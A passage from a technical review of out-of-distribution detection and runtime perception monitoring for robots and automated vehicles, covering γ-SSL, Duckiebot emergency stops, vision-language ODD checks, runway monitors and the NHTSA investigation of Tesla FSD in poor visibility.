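γ-SSL's advantage shrinks when the labelled images are more varied. With BDD as the labelled dataset, an ensemble of ten ordinary networks had a slightly higher AUROC than staged γ-SSL in the Highlands (0.866 to 0.855), but γ-SSL had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.900 to 0.880). In the New Forest, γ-SSL had the higher AUROC (0.882 to 0.854), while the ensemble had a slightly larger precision-recall area (0.942 to 0.935 for the better γ-SSL version).

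After training on BDD, γ-SSL is clearly faster than the ensemble, but neither method is clearly better in other respects. The ensemble processed 17 images per second with all ten networks in memory, about a tenth of γ-SSL's rate. A developer with a varied labelled dataset and a powerful computer could reasonably choose the ensemble.

### Which part of the method matters

γ-SSL changes several things at once, so Williams and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table gives the AUROC after training on labelled Cityscapes images, without stages.

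| Version | London | New Forest | Highlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training on unlabelled images | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 |
| Cityscapes images in place of the unlabelled ones | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| Agreement encouraged on every pixel | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| No losses to spread features and prototypes | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.720 |
| Dropout instead of altered images | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.705 |
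| Full γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |

The unlabelled images helped only in combination with selective training. When the network was trained to make consistent predictions for every pixel, including those it couldn't identify, it detected its errors no better than a network trained without data from the target domain. Running the full training task on more Cityscapes images didn't help either, and it made the score worse in the Highlands.

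In his thesis, Williams also tested a separate threshold for each class, which lowered the highest $F_{0.5}$ in London from 0.893 to 0.772. Separate thresholds might have helped because traffic signs vary more in appearance than roads. Replacing the division into certain and uncertain pixels with a sliding scale lowered the highest $F_{0.5}$ from 0.893 to 0.862 and reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels from 70% to 58%.

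### Must the images come from the same place?

The obvious objection to γ-SSL is that it needs images from outside the labelled domain before the robot goes there, so developers must already have foreseen that the robot would visit a place such as the Highlands.

Williams and colleagues reply that such images are easy to get, since nobody has to label or select them. A person can drive the vehicle through the new conditions with the camera running. This works for a region or a season, but not for a flood that happens once in twenty years. Even a week of filming in the New Forest may not include a horse on the road.

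Combining two of the paper's experiments gives a stronger reply. Williams and colleagues took the network that had learned from unlabelled London images and also tested it in the other two places. The table compares the highest $F_{0.5}$ of networks trained on labelled Cityscapes images.

| Unlabelled images from | New Forest | Highlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (dropout, the best standard score) | 0.825 | 0.687 |
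| London only | 0.883 | 0.785 |
| The test location only | 0.855 | 0.678 |
| London, then the test location | 0.885 | 0.826 |

In the Highlands, training on unlabelled images from London alone beat every standard score, and it worked better than training on images from the Highlands alone. This is probably because the Cityscapes network mislabels so much in the Highlands that agreement is of little use for training, while its labels in London are right often enough to learn from. In the New Forest, adding local images to the London ones made almost no difference.

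Part of this benefit may come from the camera. The vehicle set-up was the same in all three British settings, so images from London could have taught the network how that camera renders a scene. WildDash is a better test of whether the learning carries over, because γ-SSL used none of its images in training. The network trained on London and then Highland images reached an AUROC of 0.852 on WildDash, compared with 0.803 for the best standard score.

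That gain is smaller than the one in Britain, but it came without any images from the test set's many locations. Developers still need unlabelled driving images from beyond the labelled dataset, though not necessarily from every place the robot will go.

### Does the threshold carry over?

A robot has to use the same threshold as it moves from one place to the next. Williams tested how well this works by choosing the best threshold for a network in one British setting and using it unchanged in the other two.

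With the threshold chosen in London, the London network had an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.7839 in the Highlands, compared with 0.7853 for the best threshold there. This loss of less than 0.2% was the largest in the experiment. The New Forest and Highlands networks did equally well in this respect, but London was not new to them because both had started with London images.

Developers may not need labelled images to choose the threshold, because the $\gamma$ produced by training worked about as well as a threshold chosen with 20 labelled images from the test location. Results varied much more when the threshold was chosen with only one or five labelled images, because so few images may not represent the location.

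However, a threshold can be close to the best available and still let through more errors than before. With the same threshold, the London network's $F_{0.5}$ fell from 0.893 in London to 0.784 in the Highlands. The robot would have had less reason to trust the pixels that passed, and adjusting the threshold would not have helped much.

Another reason the losses are small is that $F_{0.5}$ changes slowly near its peak. A more demanding test would fix the threshold to allow, for example, 5% wrong pixels in London, then measure the share in the Highlands at the same threshold. The published figures don't include such a test.

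### Starting from a pretrained network

The group's third method, masked γ-SSL, starts from DINOv2 and can fail in fewer ways. Williams chose a small version of the encoder, with about 22 million parameters, because a mobile robot couldn't easily run the version with a billion. The developers of DINOv2 had trained the small version to imitate the large one.

The method uses two networks that both start with the DINOv2 encoder. The first learns to label Cityscapes images and then stays fixed. The second learns the same task, but also receives unlabelled images with half of their small square patches hidden at random. Training penalises the second network where its labels for the partly hidden image differ from the fixed network's labels for the whole image, but it can avoid the penalty by being uncertain about those pixels. As in γ-SSL, the share of matching labels determines the threshold.

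Hiding patches replaces the crops and colour changes, which had required many more settings. The size of the hidden regions still matters. A large one can cover an entire traffic light, leaving no sign of it in the rest of the image, while a small one is too easy to fill in from its surroundings. Williams tried more complex schemes, such as hiding the most uncertain regions, but none worked better than hiding patches at random.

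Because the first network never changes, the two networks can't converge on the same meaningless answer. A fixed network would have been a poor source of training labels in the original γ-SSL, since a network trained only on Cityscapes too rarely labels unfamiliar places consistently. According to Williams, the DINOv2 encoder makes the labels consistent enough to learn from at the start.

Masked γ-SSL and the standard scores for DINOv2 networks estimated uncertainty about equally well on Cityscapes, but masked γ-SSL did better in the unfamiliar settings. It had the advantage of training on unlabelled images from each test location, whereas the standard networks had trained only on labelled Cityscapes images. This suggests that training on unfamiliar driving scenes still helps when a network uses a general-purpose encoder, at least one of this size.

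### Training without unfamiliar images

In *A Metacognitive Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection for Segmentation*, Gummadi, Kent and colleagues avoid using unfamiliar images. Like Vojíř and colleagues, they object to guessing what the robot will encounter, and they add that developers rarely have unfamiliar images when they design the robot.

Their method makes its own substitutes. It takes 500 Cityscapes images, keeps 12 classes as they are and blurs everything else until it is unrecognisable. The segmentation network then trains to label familiar pixels correctly and to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for blurred ones:

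$$L = \sum_{\text{familiar}} L_{ce} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{blurred}} H(p)$$

Here $L_{ce}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, $H(p)$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much the blurred pixels count.

A second, much smaller network checks the output of the first. It receives only the predicted class and entropy of each pixel, not the camera image, and learns from labelled Cityscapes images to predict where the first network's predictions are wrong. Context can help it, because high entropy is normal along the border between grass and a bush but suspicious in the middle of a road.

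The table shows results on LostAndFound and two sets from Fishyscapes, another benchmark of unknown objects in street scenes. Each cell gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with unknown objects as positives, then the false positive rate at 95% detection, both in percent.

| Method | LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Fishyscapes Static |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 26 / 17 | 5 / 36 | 18 / 19 |
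| Entropy | 44 / 22 | 13 / 33 | 35 / 18 |
| Gummadi and colleagues | 70 / 12 | 23 / 46 | 65 / 35 |
| Entropy, trained with COCO objects | 76 / 10 | 41 / 37 | 81 / 9 |

Training on blurred street scenes gives much of the benefit of training on real photographs of other objects from COCO, particularly on LostAndFound. Gummadi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap on Fishyscapes to COCO containing objects similar to those in the test.

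However, when set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, this method has a higher false positive rate than plain entropy on both Fishyscapes sets. The checking network seems to be responsible, because without it the rate was 24% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 15% on Fishyscapes Static. The rates varied a lot between training runs, so their exact size is uncertain.

The complete method takes 31 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. Gummadi and colleagues say that it works poorly if the first network's entropy is unreliable, and that they tried only one way of creating substitutes. They did not test it on a physical robot or in completely unfamiliar surroundings, such as a Highland moor.

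### Widening the domain instead

Developers can try to enlarge a robot's domain instead of detecting when the robot has left it. Williams lists the main ways to do this as labelling more varied images, adapting the network with unlabelled images from the new setting, and starting from a general-purpose encoder. He concentrates on detection because labelling enough images would be so difficult.

The network in *OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides off-road scenes into ground that a vehicle can cross and ground it can't. It combines the camera image with *surface normals*, which describe the direction each patch of ground faces.

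The method describes a scene by its weather, time of day and type of road. A model trained on pairs of images and text estimates the probability of each option separately, and the method multiplies them. If the model gives 80% to snow, 90% to night and 70% to gravel, a snowy gravel road at night gets about 50%, even if no training image showed that combination. The method uses these probabilities to weight stored text descriptions and produce a reference point for the scene. It then matches the camera and surface features to that reference point with *optimal transport*, a mathematical technique for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

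To test this, Zhao and colleagues divided two off-road datasets so that some combinations of weather, time and road appeared only in the test images. The table shows the mean overlap between the predicted and correct regions for one of these datasets, ORFD.

| Network | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OFF-Net | 92.3% | 68.4% |
| M2F2-Net | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| ROD | 93.7% | 88.8% |
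| OT-Drive | 95.4% | 95.2% |

OT-Drive's score barely fell on the new combinations, while two of the older networks lost more than 20 points. OT-Drive scored 89.8%, 14 points ahead of the next best network, when trained on ORFD and tested on new combinations in the other dataset, ORAD-3D. A correct map of the ground is much more useful to a robot that has to cross a snowy track at night than a warning that the map may be wrong.

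However, the test covers a limited kind of novelty. The new combinations in ORFD come from only two scenes, and those in ORAD-3D from four. Each combination also consists of conditions already in the network's vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a fixed list of scenes.

This repeats the softmax problem at the level of the whole scene. If "dust storm" is missing from the list of weather types, the method will still assign a dust storm one of the listed types. The method as published has no score for "none of these" and was not tested on whether it can flag its own errors.

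Even if a network labels images better in new conditions, developers would still have to show that the robot operates safely there before extending its ODD. This requires labelled test images and trials on the ground.

In practice, widening and detecting are not entirely separate choices, because γ-SSL does some of both. Training on unlabelled images raised the share of correctly labelled pixels in London from 57% to 70% and improved the uncertainty scores. However, better labels in a new place also make the scores less useful for detecting that a robot has left its ODD, as with the delivery robot whose network had trained on downpours.

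## Evidence from robots in operation and from monitors outside the network

Most of the experiments so far used stored images, so the timing of an alarm and the robot's response to it did not affect the results. On a moving robot, a warning helps only if it arrives in time and something acts on it. The warning can also come from a monitor outside the segmentation network.

### A small robot that could stop itself

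In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) connected an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to the wheels of a Duckiebot, a small, cheap vehicle that follows a lane on a model road. The Duckiebot has one forward-facing camera and does all its processing on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer.

The detector is a separate network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into 30 numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. For each number, the encoder outputs a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Training keeps these curves close to one fixed curve for familiar images. Unfamiliar images tend to produce curves that differ more from it, so the score adds up the differences:

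$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in Z} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_i(x)\,\|\,p\bigr)$$

$q_i(x)$ is the encoder's curve for number $i$, $p$ is the fixed curve, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. $Z$ is the set of numbers most useful for recognising unfamiliar images. If $p$ has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, as is usual, a curve identical to $p$ adds nothing to the score, and one with a mean of 2 and the same spread adds 2.

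Yuhas and colleagues trained the detector on 2,350 ordinary driving images and 620 images of their own track with a clear lane. Any obstacle in the lane counted as OOD. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for familiar images, and a higher score triggered an emergency stop. They ran ten trials with each of four obstacles. In each trial, the robot started 70 cm from the obstacle and drove towards it.

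The robot stopped before the obstacle in 35 of the 40 trials, or 87.5%, at a median distance of 14.5 cm. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.

The five collisions happened because the alarm came too late. In every trial, the camera captured at least one image with a score above the threshold before the robot reached the obstacle, but in these five the detector finished processing it only after the impact. A typical check took about 0.54 seconds, and the camera supplied 30 images per second, so the detector examined roughly one image in 16. The last two checks before each collision took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds each. Sending images and motor commands between programs took almost no time. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the operating system caused the delays, because it did not guarantee the detector processor time when needed.

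The threshold also makes the success rate hard to interpret. By design, about one in five images of a clear lane would exceed it. The detector ran about seven times per trial, so if these false alarms were independent, the robot would stop in almost 80% of trials even if the lane were empty. The paper reports no trials on an empty lane, so it's unclear how many of the 35 stops were responses to the obstacle. Many probably were, because 20 of them were within 20 cm of the obstacle.

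Yuhas and colleagues also used the recorded scores to simulate other thresholds. A lower threshold made the robot stop further from the obstacle and reduced collisions, but it also produced more stops when the obstacle was still at a safe distance.

The Duckiebot followed its lane using conventional image processing that found white lines. No trained network steered it, so the trials didn't show the detector catching a network's errors. They did show that a separate detector running on very modest hardware can stop a robot, and that a correct alarm can still come too late.

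### Confident forecasts from a disturbed robot

In a case study from RoboSAPIENS, a European project on robots that adapt to unforeseen situations, about half of a mobile robot's forecasts were out-of-distribution yet confident. This result is too narrow to show that the robot failed to detect its own errors.

Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins*, used a transformer network to forecast a robot's next positions from its recent ones. It doesn't process camera images, so it isn't a segmentation network. Another part of the network tries to reconstruct each forecast, and the method marks the forecast as out of distribution (OOD) if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. Monte Carlo dropout produces several versions of the forecast, and the method marks it as uncertain if the variance between them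 is above a second threshold. Isaku and colleagues set both thresholds from familiar data. A forecast is "OOD and confident" if only its reconstruction error is above the threshold.

The robot drove between waypoints in a simulated office. For 80 seconds, the researchers added random noise to its odometry, the robot's running estimate of its position and movement. All the forecasts were confident, and 51% were OOD while 49% were familiar.

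The 51% is the share of forecasts that the detector flagged, mostly correctly, not an error rate. It depends on how much of the recording was noisy. More worryingly, the variance never exceeded its threshold, so a monitor that relied on dropout alone would have missed the entire disturbance.

Variance was more useful in the project's other case study, a simulated ferry in wind, waves and currents. There, 33% to 39% of forecasts were OOD and uncertain, and fewer than 5% were OOD and confident. Isaku and colleagues suggest that the office robot's network may have been overconfident because its training data varied so little.

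A detector can have a high AUROC and still use a poor threshold. For the ferry, a simpler detector that used only the forecasting error had an AUROC of 0.96 on random manoeuvres. At the threshold it actually used, however, it classified practically none of the normal forecasts as normal, so it would have sounded an alarm almost constantly on a ship.

Isaku and colleagues evaluated all these detections on simulated data and didn't test whether a robot that responded to them would behave more safely.

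### Asking a vision-language model about the ODD

A vision-language model is trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture. It could therefore check a camera image against the written operational design domain (ODD), including conditions that a rain gauge or satellite receiver can't measure. If engineers changed the ODD, they would only have to change the question they give the model.

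Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested this idea at Volkswagen and several partner institutions. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, based partly on ISO's list of ODD attributes, and asked four models, none trained for the task, to name the conditions. The table shows how often each model named the main condition in the image.

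| Group (number of conditions) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather (12) | 72% | 69% | 77% | 32% |
| Traffic signs (27) | 74% | 72% | 67% | 57% |
| Road markings (55) | 68% | 72% | 62% | 46% |
| Scenery (96) | 74% | 75% | 68% | 51% |
| Trigger conditions (42) | 69% | 72% | 65% | 26% |
| All (232) | 72% | 73% | 67% | 45% |

"Trigger conditions" are properties of the surroundings that can cause problems for an automated vehicle, such as a sign that is hard to read. The models were better at common, obvious things than at fine details. Maverick was less reliable on rare markings and local damage to the road, while Molmo did poorly on lane counts, damage and bad weather.

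Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the conditions. If one of those conditions were outside a robot's ODD, the robot could carry on driving without an alarm. The model might detect the condition in a later image, but if it failed because it didn't recognise a type of road marking, it would probably fail on the next image too.

The test was also fairly easy. Ünal and colleagues chose images that showed each condition clearly, mostly in daylight, tested several ways of asking the question on those same images, and selected the best. They gave each image only one correct label, so the results don't show how often a model named a condition that wasn't there.

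Ünal and colleagues measured false detections on Mapillary Vistas, a set of street images with broader and more familiar categories. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects present, and 82% of the objects it reported were real. Gemini found 98%, but only 71% of its reports were correct. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false report could trigger an unnecessary emergency response.

The best prompt divided the conditions among five queries, each addressed to a different imaginary expert, and told the model to reason step by step. Each image required about 24,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions and had to be sent five times. Checking one image every ten seconds would use 8.8 million tokens an hour, not counting the images. The study reports token counts, not response times, so it doesn't show whether an answer would arrive in time.

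Prompts that used fewer tokens were less accurate. With GPT-4o, five queries without the detailed reasoning took about 2,100 tokens and recognised 59% of the conditions. A single list of all the conditions took about 1,400 tokens and recognised 40%. Adding steps didn't always help. The model recognised only 36% when it had to check its own answers and 22% when it first had to name the type of road. Ünal and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes that carried over into later answers.

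They conclude that these models aren't good enough to monitor an ODD on their own in a moving vehicle. They consider the models more suitable for checking a planned route in advance, when a person can correct mistakes. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be tested on the less common conditions, because good results on ordinary roads and buildings are little evidence of good results on those.

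### Three monitors on one runway detector

The runway study by Dario and colleagues compares a monitor of the ODD with a monitor of OOD input and a monitor of the network's errors, all on the same task. The network is an object detector that draws a box around the runway. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, places the box badly or draws a box where there is no runway.

The ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and angles. The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, number of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the image is). It flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor examines the detector's internal values for each box the detector draws, and flags values outside the ranges recorded for correct detections during training.

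On 2,212 unaltered test images, the detector made an error in 20.2%. The published figures imply the following results:

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct images flagged | Errors among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Error | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors flag almost half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues emphasise as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would remove about 41% of the errors, so the improvement over chance is small. Most of it comes from the error monitor. Nearly 18% of the images that pass all three monitors still contain an error.

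The ODD monitor's results support the distinction between leaving the ODD and making an error. The detector was right on about 78% of images outside the permitted range and 80% of images inside it, so neither its errors nor a score that predicted them perfectly would have revealed that the aircraft had left the ODD.

The monitors performed very differently on the altered images. The table shows results for the strongest version of each alteration. It omits the ODD monitor because that monitor doesn't use the image.

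| Alteration | Images with an error | OOD monitor: errors flagged / correct images flagged | Error monitor: errors flagged / correct images flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 61% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 70% / 73% | 20% / 18% |
| Noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

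The OOD monitor detected most of these changes, but it couldn't identify which images the detector would get wrong. In heavy fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71% of them. Rejecting them may be acceptable if heavy fog is outside the ODD, as it was here.

The monitor also failed to detect frosted blur of medium strength, which almost doubled the share of images with an error, from 20% to 39%. It flagged 19% of the blurred images, the same share as without blur. The monitor uses four simple measurements, so it can only detect changes that affect at least one of them.

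The error monitor was the most useful of the three on ordinary images, but under strong noise and out-of-focus blur it flagged correct images more often than wrong ones. This is possibly because it examines only the boxes the detector draws, so it may have nothing to examine if the detector misses the runway. The hand-segmentation ensemble had a similar weakness with hands it missed.

Dario and colleagues recommend applying the OOD monitor first, then running the error monitor on the images that remain. This order makes sense because the altered images also disrupt the network that the error monitor depends on. But they consider the number of false alarms too high for a safety-critical system. The study uses only synthetic images and a network that detects a single kind of object, so the percentages may not apply to street segmentation.

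### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The clearest public case of vehicles in use failing to detect poor conditions in time involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires a human to watch the road and be ready to take over.

On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into an estimated 2.41 million Tesla vehicles in response to four reported crashes involving the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the suspected problem as a failure to "react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". NHTSA said it wanted to find out whether FSD could detect and respond to such conditions, whether similar crashes had occurred, and how Tesla had changed the system.

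On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. The agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. By then, NHTSA had reports of nine incidents that might be related, including one fatal crash and two crashes with injuries, and was examining six more.

The analysis concentrates on what Tesla calls degradation detection, a runtime monitor that should recognise when poor visibility affects the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA wants to know whether the warning comes early enough for the driver to respond. It is asking much the same question about a vehicle in everyday use that researchers ask about uncertainty scores.

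Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's preliminary finding that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver, "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where the system failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

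Tesla updated its degradation detection after the fatal crash, in which a car struck a pedestrian. According to Jalopnik, the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. That suggests the monitor has more than one weakness, although NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion.

A separate sensor might have helped. Cheng and colleagues list redundancy as one way to detect perception errors during operation, for example by comparing a network's output with data from another kind of sensor. Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so a radar reading of an obstacle that the cameras missed could have served as a warning. Radar could also have produced false alarms, and the public findings don't show how many of these crashes it would have prevented.

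The investigation has continued since the upgrade. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about FSD's possible failure to detect reduced visibility and alert drivers in time. According to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of a report by the news site Electrek, the letter contained 24 requests, with replies due by 12 August. NHTSA reportedly asked for material related to an internal Tesla document about radar, and for information on a 2024 change that turned the red degradation warning yellow and removed its sound. If the warning was changed in this way, a driver could miss it even when the monitor had issued it correctly.

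The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, describes it as an active investigation.

### What a crash record can't isolate

NHTSA investigates complete systems and has not publicly attributed these crashes to a segmentation network. When a Tesla hits a vehicle in bright glare, the camera may have captured too little detail for any network to use. Alternatively, the network may have processed a usable image incorrectly, or the monitor may have failed to detect the problem. The warning may have come on time but been too weak, or the driver may not have been paying attention. Several of these failures can contribute to the same crash, and each would require a different remedy.

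Crash records also give no failure rate, because nobody outside the company can tell from nine incidents how often the monitor correctly warned a driver in fog or glare, or how often it failed without a crash. Crashes may even have been under-reported because of limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling, according to the NHTSA findings quoted by Jalopnik.

Digital Trends reports that on 13 October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside. FSD may have failed to recognise the closed road, but the main evidence that it was engaged is the driver's statement that he had been asleep with it on. Investigators had not confirmed this, and the police had not released the car's model or software version.

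Official reports don't necessarily fill these gaps. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) draws on US federal records in which one of Tesla's systems was reported as engaged in each crash, but redactions limit what the public can learn from those records. To attribute a crash to segmentation, investigators would need the camera images, the network's labels for them and the times of any warnings.
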